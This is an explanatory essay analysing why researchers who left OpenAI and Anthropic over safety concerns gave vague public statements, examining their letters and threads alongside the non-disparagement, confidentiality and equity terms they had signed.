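# What departing AI safety researchers leave vague in their public statements, and why

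## Who leaves, what they sign and what they publish

Researchers who leave artificial intelligence (AI) companies over safety often announce it publicly, but often don't say clearly what went wrong. Mrinank Sharma, for example, left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He later posted the letter on X, and *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted it in full. Sharma did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or what anyone had set aside.

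A departure statement is a letter, post, thread or article in which someone announces or explains leaving a company. Sharma's was vague because he signalled a problem but made no specific claim about it. A specific claim identifies an event, decision, date, document or person, so others could check it.

This is puzzling, because people like Sharma seem to have good reason to be specific. They gave up sought-after jobs and had seen things that outsiders cannot, but told the public almost nothing that a journalist or regulator could follow up. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised the question in June 2024, when eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risk. In the accompanying New York Times article, Platformer found only one specific complaint from the group's organiser: some employees believed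 that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

Departing researchers may say so little because they have promised not to criticise the company, stand to lose shares, or owe the company secrecy. They may also worry about their next job, or about friends who still work there. Or they may have lost trust slowly, without any single incident. Outsiders cannot observe their motives directly, so most of the evidence is what they have said about themselves. But the promises, shares and secrecy all depend on documents that employees sign, and outsiders know a fair amount about those.

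### What safety staff do

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most often here, but Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier AI companies.

Their safety staff do several different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on this problem for future systems much smarter than people, until the company dissolved the team in May 2024. Other staff test models for dangerous abilities or build defences against misuse. Sharma's team at Anthropic worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. Others work on policy. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the world are for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines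 AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Companies also keep reorganising their safety work. OpenAI disbanded a second group, Mission Alignment, in early 2026, and it has been moving safety researchers closer to the engineers who build the models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, researchers who sit with the builders can catch a problem earlier, but a separate team is better placed to push back against a launch. These reorganisations make resignations harder to interpret, because a person whose team has just been disbanded has a reason to leave even if nothing dangerous happened.

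### The papers, in the order an employee signs them

A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 and resigned in early 2024 is a useful example because journalists later obtained many of the documents from that period.

The employment contract comes first, and it can include a promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic used to include one in some contracts outside the United States, but at OpenAI that promise came much later.

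As a condition of getting the job, researchers accept a confidentiality duty not to reveal the company's internal information. They accept it before they know anything worth keeping secret, and it continues after they leave. The duty covers both flattering and damaging information, so a former employee who publicly praises an unreleased model may breach it, as may one who attacks the model.

People who join start-ups often accept a lower starting salary in return for a grant of shares that could be worth millions if the company does well, as Business Insider explains. The shares vest, meaning that they become the employee's, as the employee completes an agreed period of service. An employee who leaves normally loses any unvested shares. Many companies also set a "cliff", a minimum period before any shares vest. Anthropic's cliff is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jacob Coxon,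 a researcher who resigned in September 2026, had worked there for four months, so he left with no Anthropic shares. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

OpenAI's version was unusual in two ways. The company paid staff in "profit participation units", which holders could sell only at sales it organised, so former employees still needed its cooperation to turn vested units into money. The joining papers also required departing employees to sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose their units, including the vested ones. The researcher agreed to this in 2021 without seeing the release.

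Researchers who resigned from OpenAI received exit papers that included a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company, for instance over unpaid wages. OpenAI's release also included several promises by the employee. The most relevant here is the non-disparagement clause, a contractual promise not to criticise the company, which can cover true statements and opinions. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that also tried to list the people affected, quotes the clause and explains that it had no end date.

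Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements restrict different things, though people who discuss these cases often call both "NDAs". A former employee who calls a company's published safety policy reckless reveals nothing internal but may well break a non-disparagement clause. Someone who describes an internal test result in neutral words reveals confidential information without criticising the company. Researchers agreed to confidentiality when they took the job and to non-disparagement when they left, with several years of earned pay at stake.

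Severance is money a company pays to someone it dismisses or lays off, usually in return for signing a release. Promises not to criticise the company are common in severance agreements, and Anthropic included them by default until it began removing them in 2024. People who resign normally get no severance, so it has little to do with most of the departures discussed here, but it could matter for dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", and that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

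Not everyone who left OpenAI went through the whole sequence. In the comments under the *Canaries* post, one former employee describes leaving before the vesting cliff, with no vested equity and no promise not to criticize the company. Another worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was purely a non-profit and gave out no equity, so their exit agreement contained no threat to shares. The date of leaving matters at least as much. In May 2024, after the terms became public, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them. So an explanation that fits someone who left in April 2024 may not fit someone who left in 2026, even if their statements sound alike.

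### Notes, threads, essays and articles

Some departure statements begin as goodbye notes to colleagues. Sharma's did, and so did Richard Ngo's. Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in November 2024, posted a message on the company's Slack and then shared it on X, according to Data Center Dynamics. Such a note can be short on detail because its first readers know the background. Ngo wrote of having "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months". Colleagues could probably say which events. Outsiders can only guess that they included the OpenAI board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

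Others go straight to social media. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, at first posted only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later he posted a thread accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). A thread is a chain of short posts, which leaves little room for the evidence behind each claim. X also allows longer posts, and Coxon used one. It had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026).

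A personal essay has no such limit and no editor. Brundage published a long one on Substack in October 2024 to explain his resignation from OpenAI, and Meyer (2024) reported the departure the next day in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

Newspaper articles are the rarest form of public statement. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026 and tied it to a specific issue, the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT (CNN summarised the essay that week). Opinion pages give writers limited space, but editors normally want to know what a piece is about. This may push writers to be specific, although one essay is weak evidence for that.

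Interviews also work differently, because a reporter can ask follow-up questions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024. The following month he told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running forum post about that month's resignations, records the remark. In an interview with Axios the day after his post, Coxon explained what had happened to his shares.

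The form explains some of the missing detail, but probably not much. Sharma had room for more than 500 words, a poem and, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, four footnotes, so he could also have described an incident.

### The cases

These are the main departures from May 2024 to autumn 2026. Kokotajlo comes first because in May, a month after leaving, he publicly explained his decision.

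| Date | Who left | How the public heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, governance | Interview with Vox | *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* |
| 14 May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, chief scientist | Post on X | Goldman and Kahn |
| 14 May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI, alignment | Two-word post, then a thread on 17 May | Goldman and Kahn |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI, AGI readiness | Personal essay | Meyer |
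| November 2024 | Richard Ngo, OpenAI, governance | Internal note, shared on X | Data Center Dynamics |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, safeguards research | Internal letter, shared on X | Hawley |
| 11 February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, research | New York Times essay | CNN |
| Summer 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, Josh Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI, safety and ethics | Announcement (Heidecke) and press reports | Tom's Guide |
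| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, pretraining | Long post on X | Fortune |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, safety (fired) | Public dispute with the company | ABC News |

Unlike the others, Coxon was not a safety researcher. He worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge quantities of text. He belongs with the others because of why he resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that he accused both of his employers of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives".

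All of these people made the news, so they are a poor guide to leavers in general. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* names a dozen or so of them, most of whom drew far less attention than Leike. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, announced his resignation on a forum in early 2024 without giving a reason, and answered "no comment" when a reader asked why. The *Canaries* post estimated that over 500 former OpenAI employees, in all kinds of jobs, might have signed the exit agreement. At the time, five had publicly reported being released from it.

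The table omits researchers who left without saying anything publicly, including any whom a contract or fear kept silent. The cases therefore show how people speak once they have decided to say something, and they probably make departing researchers as a group look more talkative than they are.

Silence about the reasons for leaving does not always hide a disagreement. Two other Anthropic employees who left in early 2026, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, said that they wanted to "start something new", and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. Tom's Guide similarly says that, without evidence, it would be unfair to assume that a shared disagreement lay behind the three OpenAI departures of summer 2026.

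Some researchers also speak out without leaving. After Coxon's post, two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of it, and Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Because of how these cases were selected, counting rows can't reliably show what share of leavers are vague or how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. A single case can still rule out an explanation. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to lose, so a threat to shares in that company cannot explain any lack of detail in his criticism of it.

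## What the statements say and what they leave out

Readers call a departure statement vague when they still cannot check what went wrong after reading it. A statement can be vague in several ways, and each suggests something different about its author. Someone who leaves out a name may be protecting a colleague, while someone who writes "might" may be unsure.

### Five kinds of vagueness

General wording can fit several events without identifying any of them. Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage on policy research at OpenAI and left in late 2024, told colleagues that "some of the shifts" over the past year or so had unsettled her. A Futurism reporter couldn't tell which changes she meant, but noted that the period matched the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. It also matches the end of the Superalignment team and the departures of Leike and Sutskever, and "shifts"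 could refer to any or all of these events.

Omission means leaving out a fact that the reader needs. Leike's first post, "I resigned", is clear but gives no reason. Campbell, by contrast, mentions shifts without saying which ones.

Hedging weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, as when Ngo wrote that "it feels like" he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to help make AGI go well. Hedges can be honest, and a hedged claim can still be specific. "The company will probably release the model on Friday" is hedged, but readers can check whether the release happened that day.

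A statement is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. Sharma wrote of Anthropic that "we constantly face pressures" to set aside what matters most. "We" could mean the staff, under pressure from their managers, or the company as a whole, under pressure from competitors and investors. These are different complaints, because managers who pressure their staff deserve more blame than managers who are themselves under pressure from the market. Campbell's "shifts", by contrast, has only one meaning, but too many events fit it.

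Implicature is what a statement conveys without saying it, which the speaker can later deny having meant. Campbell ended her message with advice for her colleagues, including "Try to say true things even if they are inconvenient". Taken literally, this would suit any workplace. But people rarely advise others to do what they already do, so a reader will gather that someone at OpenAI was avoiding inconvenient truths, though Campbell could deny that she meant this.

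The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term, noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. Campbell could have added "as you already do", and her advice would still make sense. Leike wrote in his later thread that "OpenAI must become a safety-first AGI company." He couldn't have added "and it already is one" without contradicting himself, so he committed himself to the view that OpenAI did not put safety first.

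People who leave a company usually thank it, so the coldness of Leike's two-word post also conveyed something. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions in *OpenAI: Exodus*. One commenter, James Miller, argued that Leike must have known people would read the missing pleasantries as a sign that he thought very badly of OpenAI's direction and wasn't free to say so.

Strongly worded statements can still be vague. In the resignation post that Axios quoted, Coxon wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", a claim that doesn't identify any of those people.

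### Six questions

Anyone who wants to follow up on a departure statement needs to know six things:

- What happened?
- When did it happen?
- Who decided it?
- What did the author do about it?
- What evidence exists?
- What should change?

An answer is complete if an outsider could check it or, for proposed changes, act on it. The question of what should change is probably the easiest to answer, because researchers can answer it without revealing anything about the past.

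The table applies these questions to five statements. Mowshowitz reproduced Leike's thread and Sutskever's farewell in full. Data Center Dynamics and Transformer quoted Ngo's message at length, and Campbell published her own statement. Sharma reposted his letter, with its footnotes, on his Substack under the title *Why I Left Anthropic*.

| Question | Leike, May 2024 | Sutskever, May 2024 | Ngo, November 2024 | Campbell, late 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 |
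|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | His team sometimes lacked computing power; he disagreed with leaders over priorities | No problem mentioned | Unspecified "events" | Brundage left and the AGI Readiness team closed; also unspecified "shifts" | Unspecified "pressures" |
| When? | "Past few months" for the shortage; "past years" for the neglect of safety | – | The last twelve months | About the last year | Throughout his two years there |
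| Who decided? | "OpenAI leadership" | – | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What did the author do about it? | Disagreed with leaders "for quite some time" | – | Not stated | Not stated | Wrote internal documents; worked on internal transparency |
| What evidence exists? | His own account as team leader | – | None offered | The closure was public; none offered for the "shifts" | Two internal documents that he says he cannot share |
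| What should change? | Much more work in eight listed areas | – | Colleagues should be clear about when decisions serve the mission | Four pieces of advice to colleagues | Humanity's wisdom must grow; no request to Anthropic |

A single statement can be much vaguer on one question than on another. Campbell gives the most checkable account of what happened, because a team's closure is a definite event, but she doesn't say what she did about the changes that bothered her. Sharma gives no example of the pressures, but he says how he responded to the problem inside the company. These five statements are hard to rank by vagueness, since the order would change with the question.

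The table measures how easily an outsider could follow up a complaint. It doesn't measure whether the complaint is true or how much it matters, so a trivial complaint that is easy to check would score well.

### Sutskever, Ngo and Campbell

Sutskever's farewell doesn't count as a vague statement, despite the dashes in his column, because he didn't signal a problem. He expressed confidence that OpenAI would develop "both safe and beneficial" AGI under the leadership of Altman, Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Jakub Pachocki. He said that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally and that he would give details "in due time". He later started his own company.

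Sutskever's farewell omits the important fact that, six months earlier, he had been one of the board members who tried to fire Altman. Altman's message about the departure, which OpenAI (2024) published the same day, doesn't mention it either. Altman wrote that Sutskever and OpenAI "are going to part ways", which could describe either a resignation or a dismissal. Sutskever wrote that the decision was his own. Both men said Sutskever would work on a new project next, but neither described it.

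Outsiders could not tell how much weight to give Sutskever's confidence. Lukas Gloor, another commenter whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought that Sutskever had either given in to pressure to be agreeable or wasn't especially worried about the company. Sutskever could easily have thanked everyone without mentioning safety, so his mentioning it is some evidence that his confidence was sincere. But people often offer praise in farewells for reasons that have little to do with what they believe.

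Ngo, a governance researcher, described the effect on him much more clearly than the cause. According to Data Center Dynamics, he wrote to his colleagues that the events of the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He described the cause only as events about which he still had questions. He didn't say whom he had asked, or whether anyone had refused to answer.

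Ngo said that "there was no single main driver" of his decision. He thought OpenAI was on track to build AGI, but that he and others had found it much harder to help AGI "go well". One difficulty he mentioned was that the scale of what AGI might do can amplify people's biases and tribalism. This would apply to any AI company and its critics. Losing trust in a company's leaders is different from objecting to its safety policies, and his message is compatible with either.

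Ngo's last lines come closer to criticism. Transformer reported that he hoped his colleagues would find "clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission". The word "actually" suggests that some decisions did not serve it, but Ngo could disclaim that implication without contradicting what he wrote. He also wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI.

Campbell explained quite well why she resigned. Brundage had left, OpenAI had dissolved the AGI Readiness team, and she no longer saw a place inside the company for her kind of policy research. She thought she could better pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AGI from outside.

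Readers can't tell from Campbell's statement what was wrong at OpenAI. She was unhappy about the "shifts" and about losing "so many people who shaped our culture", but she didn't describe the old culture or say how the new one differed. She advised colleagues to remember that the mission is more than building AGI, to consider that the current approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for far more powerful systems, to say true things, and to act with appropriate gravity. Each item could imply a criticism, but a thoughtful person might also say the same things on leaving a company she had no serious complaint about.

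A person can explain why they left and still be vague about what worries them. Press coverage tends to treat the two as the same, partly because a resignation over safety makes a better story than one after a reorganisation.

### Leike's thread

Leike's thread is the most openly critical of the five statements. He first listed his team's achievements and thanked the people he had worked with. Then he wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about "core priorities" until they reached a "breaking point" (also reported in Fortune, 2024). He didn't say what happened at that point. Perhaps the leadership turned down a particular request, or he got tired of arguing.

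Leike's clearest complaint was about computing power, or "compute", which researchers need to train and test AI models. He wrote that over the previous few months "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that important research was getting harder to do. As head of the team, he would have known whether it was short of compute. His complaint is the best example in the five statements of an insider telling the public something it could not have seen for itself.

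Leike did not mention that in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then to this work, over four years. The promise would have made the shortage more embarrassing for the company. Mowshowitz nonetheless summarised him as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its public commitments. That was a natural inference and may have been correct, but Leike did not say it in the thread, and the shortage alone doesn't prove it, because a team can run short in some months while the company is still on course to deliver a four-year total.

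The shortage also has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI's leaders might have moved computing power from safety research to products, as the rest of the thread suggests, or every research team might have been short. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how much computing power Leike's team requested and received, and how other teams fared, but Leike gave no figures. A claim such as "in March we asked for a thousand chips for one experiment and got two hundred" (an invented example) would have been far easier to check.

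The most famous line in Leike's thread is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't name a product, or a process that OpenAI had skipped or shortened. Many readers probably thought of GPT-4o, a new model with a lifelike voice that OpenAI had released the day before he resigned. But he dated the problem to "the past years", which suggests it began before that launch.

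Mowshowitz found it conspicuous that Leike never referred to Altman. The phrase "OpenAI leadership" refers to a small group of executives, but Leike was an executive himself, so it is unclear exactly whom the phrase includes.

Leike was more precise about what he wanted. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed eight areas: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (making models hold up against deliberate attacks), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He didn't say how much more effort, or which area mattered most, but someone at OpenAI could have turned the list into a budget proposal.

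Leike's thread was easy to answer because it criticised OpenAI's priorities only in general terms. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do on safety, and he and Brockman followed up with a longer reply that, in Mowshowitz's view, added nothing new. If Leike had accused OpenAI of making a particular bad decision, they would have had to defend it, deny it, or visibly avoid the subject.

### Sharma's letter

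The best-known sentence in Sharma's letter, "The world is in peril", is about the state of the world, not Anthropic. He explains in the next sentence that the danger comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. In a footnote, he adds that some people call this the "poly-crisis". CNN put the sentence at the top of an article about researchers who gave warnings as they left, some of whom thought their companies were moving too fast, but Sharma said nothing about Anthropic's speed. He wrote that humanity's wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world, which could refer to AI companies but could equally refer to nuclear weapons or climate change.

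The criticism of Anthropic comes a few lines later. Sharma wrote that living by one's values is hard, and that he had seen this repeatedly in himself, at the company and in society at large. He mentioned "pressures to set aside what matters most" only when writing about the organisation.

Sharma made his charge against Anthropic much weaker by saying that he and everyone else also find it hard to live by their values. That makes Anthropic sound like an ordinary organisation, and a reader can't tell whether he thought it was better or worse than other companies. He also didn't say that anyone had given in to the pressures, for example by dropping a safety test. The letter is consistent with a company that faced constant pressure and mostly resisted.

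Some readers found a more definite accusation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took Sharma to be suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and it listed compromises that included money from authoritarian governments and work with the US Department of Defense and the software company Palantir. Sharma mentioned none of these. He didn't describe a drift either, since he said he had seen the difficulty "throughout" his time there. The Decoder may have guessed correctly what he had in mind, but his wording gives the guess little support.

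Sharma gave reasons for leaving, although CNN wrote that he hadn't. He wanted work that felt fully consistent with his integrity. He planned to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and do more coaching and community building. These reasons are sincere as far as anyone can tell, and they would make sense even if nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic. But "integrity" is another ambiguous word. He may have meant that some of his work at Anthropic had been against his conscience, or just that it had used only one part of him. The second reading fits better with the rest of the sentence, in which he says he wants to use more of his "particularities".

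Sharma said more than Leike about what he had done to address the problem. He was especially proud of his recent efforts to help Anthropic live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms". He didn't explain what these were, but the phrase suggests that he had tried to change how the company worked before he left. His most specific claim is in a footnote, where he gives the titles of two internal documents that discuss the pressures in more detail and says confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them.

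In the note introducing the letter on his Substack page, Sharma also wrote that there was "a lot I want to share", but that he would be silent for a while to rest and reflect. Readers who suspected that there was more to the story were right that he had more to say, but he did not confirm that it was about an incident, or even about Anthropic.

### Hitzig's article

Hitzig left OpenAI on the same day Sharma left Anthropic. Her New York Times essay ran under the headline "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it in full.

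Hitzig opens by saying that OpenAI had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week, which is easy to check. The Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC dates the start of the tests to 9 February and notes that the first ones covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* compared the two departures, contrasting the "vague, unnamed crisis" in Sharma's letter with the real and imminent problem in Hitzig's essay.

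Hitzig also said that she didn't think advertising was immoral, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. But she worried that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden motive, and that advertisers could use that record to manipulate them.

Hitzig's argument about OpenAI was a prediction. The company had promised to label ads clearly, put them below ChatGPT's answers, and keep them from influencing those answers. She thought the first ads would probably comply but expected later ones not to, because the money would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared this with Facebook, which promised users control over their data and votes on policy changes, then dropped the votes and weakened the privacy protections. Hitzig often hedges with words such as "probably" and "may", but her prediction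 is specific enough that in a few years anyone will be able to check whether OpenAI kept its promises about ads.

She was just as specific about what should change, and offered three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI to replace expensive human work could pay a surcharge, which would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom companies already subsidise rural phone and broadband service in a similar way.
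- OpenAI could keep the ads but accept a binding authority over how it uses personal data, with independent experts and user representatives on its board.
- A trust or cooperative could control the data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests. Hitzig's example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

Hitzig's statement is a different kind of document from the others, but almost everything specific in it was already public. OpenAI had announced the ads and published the principles, and Facebook's history is well known. Hitzig relied on others' reporting even when she argued that OpenAI was already optimising for daily use of ChatGPT, against the spirit of its own principles.

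She became about as vague as Campbell when she turned to what she had seen as an employee. She wrote that she had gradually concluded the company no longer seemed interested in "the questions I'd joined to help answer", but not what the questions were, who had stopped asking them, or when. She also didn't say whether she had opposed the ads internally, although she had worked on how OpenAI priced its models and might well have had the chance. Sharma answers "what did the author do about it?" more fully.

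Hitzig's greater specificity is therefore weaker evidence of an insider's willingness to disclose than it seems. It is easier to be specific about a product launch than about a private meeting. The one definite event Campbell mentioned, the closure of her team, was also public. Leike's remark about computing power is harder to check than anything Hitzig wrote about ads, but outsiders learned more from it.

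None of the six, including Hitzig, identified a person who had made a decision they objected to. They did name people in friendlier contexts. Sutskever listed the leaders he had confidence in, and Sharma mentioned three former colleagues to whom he had once read a poem. Most of the six also gave advice. Any explanation of why these statements are vague has to account for this unevenness, including why Leike said publicly that his team had been short of computing power but not who had been responsible for allocating it.

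## Promises not to criticise the company

According to Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (17 May 2024), former OpenAI employees said so little because the company had made them promise not to criticise it. The exit agreement she described banned criticism for life and banned anyone who signed from admitting that it existed. OpenAI withdrew the promise within a week. The agreement probably kept some people silent, but most of the vague statements came from people who seem not to have been under such a promise, or who criticised the company anyway.

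### Disparagement and defamation

To disparage a company is to say something that makes people think less of it, even if the remark is true or a matter of opinion. Defamation is narrower, roughly a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. It is unlawful whether or not the person making the statement has signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

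If a former employee truthfully writes that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests, he has disparaged the company but not defamed it. If he signed a non-disparagement clause, the company can accuse him of breaking it, and proving that the tests were unfinished may not help him.

Opinions are safer than factual claims under defamation law because a court cannot find them false. "The company doesn't take safety seriously enough" is an opinion. "Jane Smith told the board that the tests were complete when she knew they weren't" (an invented example) is a factual claim about a named person, who can sue. Even if the claim is true, the researcher may have to fight an expensive lawsuit to get the emails that show it.

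Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation doesn't make it safe from a defamation claim. In the 1990 case Milkovich v. Lorain Journal, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a speaker who says "in my opinion he is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that justify the word. This matters especially for insiders, because readers assume they know such facts. Insiders who want to criticise safely can set out the facts behind their opinion, if they are free to reveal them, or keep the opinion too general to imply any.

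The risk also depends on whom the author names. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the author knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Altman would almost certainly count as a public figure, but a manager who divides computing power between research teams probably wouldn't. So naming a middle manager can be riskier than naming the chief executive. Leike's phrase "OpenAI leadership" avoids this problem by naming no one.

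Defamation law could therefore explain why none of the six authors named anyone who made a decision they objected to, but it can't explain much else. An author who accurately gives the date of an event, or the number of chips a team asked for, runs little risk of defaming anyone. No one in these cases seems to have cited fear of a defamation suit, either.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In a separation letter, OpenAI reminded resigning employees that they had to sign the general release within sixty days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice-president of people, signed the letter that Vox published.

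The release came next, signed for OpenAI by its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. According to the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The clause lists disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it clearly went further than ordinary defamation law. Anyone who broke it would be liable for "all damages" OpenAI incurred, with no upper limit.

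Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". A reader on a forum asked Saunders to "confirm or deny" whether he had signed any NDA related to leaving OpenAI. Anyone who had signed would have broken the agreement by answering yes. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which former employees had no complaints and which had promised not to make any. Many current employees didn't know about the promise either.

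In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign before the papers expired. When one person asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most people signed. One man refused and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him new papers in which it threatened to block him from selling his equity units, rather than to cancel them.

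OpenAI offered nothing new in return. The release listed, as the employee's payment for signing, the units that he or she had already earned.

### How OpenAI withdrew the promise

OpenAI first responded to the report by saying it would not cancel the vested units of people who refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

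This apology lifted the threat from people who had not signed. It did not release people who had.

On 22 May, Vox reported that Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that held OpenAI's equity. The documents contained the same threat to vested units. Altman may not have read every clause of a long corporate document, but the separation letter is harder to explain because it stated the threat in plain language above Kwon's signature. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019, that a team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. For the people leaving, the letter's threat to their pay mattered more than what the executives knew.

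OpenAI then told Vox that it would drop the clause and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The emails it sent to former employees didn't all make the same promise. Some commenters on the *Canaries* post quoted a version in which OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves room for a change of mind. Another version released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause and from a promise not to poach staff, but not from the secrecy clause. A former employee from 2017 received that version and was unsure how to announce it, since saying "OpenAI released me" would reveal that there had been an agreement. This person asked OpenAI for permission to talk about the agreement, and OpenAI agreed.

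In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person who leaves. Piper wrote in the same comments that Sutskever had one, and that the OpenAI staff who left to run Anthropic probably did too. The May 2024 release did not cover mutual agreements, so some of Anthropic's leaders may still be unable to criticise OpenAI, its main competitor.

Sutskever's agreement could explain why neither his farewell nor Altman's message mentioned the attempt to fire Altman, though the date of the agreement isn't public. The agreement doesn't explain why Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, because a promise not to criticise the company didn't require him to praise it.

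### How far the promise reached

The *Canaries* post interpreted the agreement as a ban on any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, so a former employee who supported a costly regulation might break it. This reading relied on a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the agreement, disagreed in the comments. He took the clause to mean only that people couldn't steal those relationships. *Canaries* replied that "interference" in contracts usually covers anything that disrupts a business, but added a note that he might be right. Hilton's reading seems closer to the wording. The agreement banned disparaging remarks on either reading, so the dispute hardly matters for departure statements.

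It was less clear whether the agreement covered fair criticism. Beth Barnes, who went on to head METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed it when she left OpenAI. She recalled assuming that OpenAI couldn't possibly sue her for saying something true or reasonable. The words "reasonably calculated to harm" give her assumption some support, since someone who publishes a safety warning can say they meant to protect the public. But the clause has no exception for true statements, and people who publish a true warning usually know it will hurt the company.

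OpenAI might also have lost in court. Barnes later received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. One weakness is that a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI gave only what the employee had already earned. Another is that employees who agreed to sign a "general release" when they joined had no reason to expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI could have argued that the units had always depended on the release. No court seems to have decided the question.

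A legally weak contract can still deter people, because even winning a lawsuit may take years and a lot of money. But Barnes thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be totally against OpenAI's interests, and Hilton thought it would have looked extremely bad. Hilton concluded that the clause's effect depended mainly on how constrained each person felt by it.

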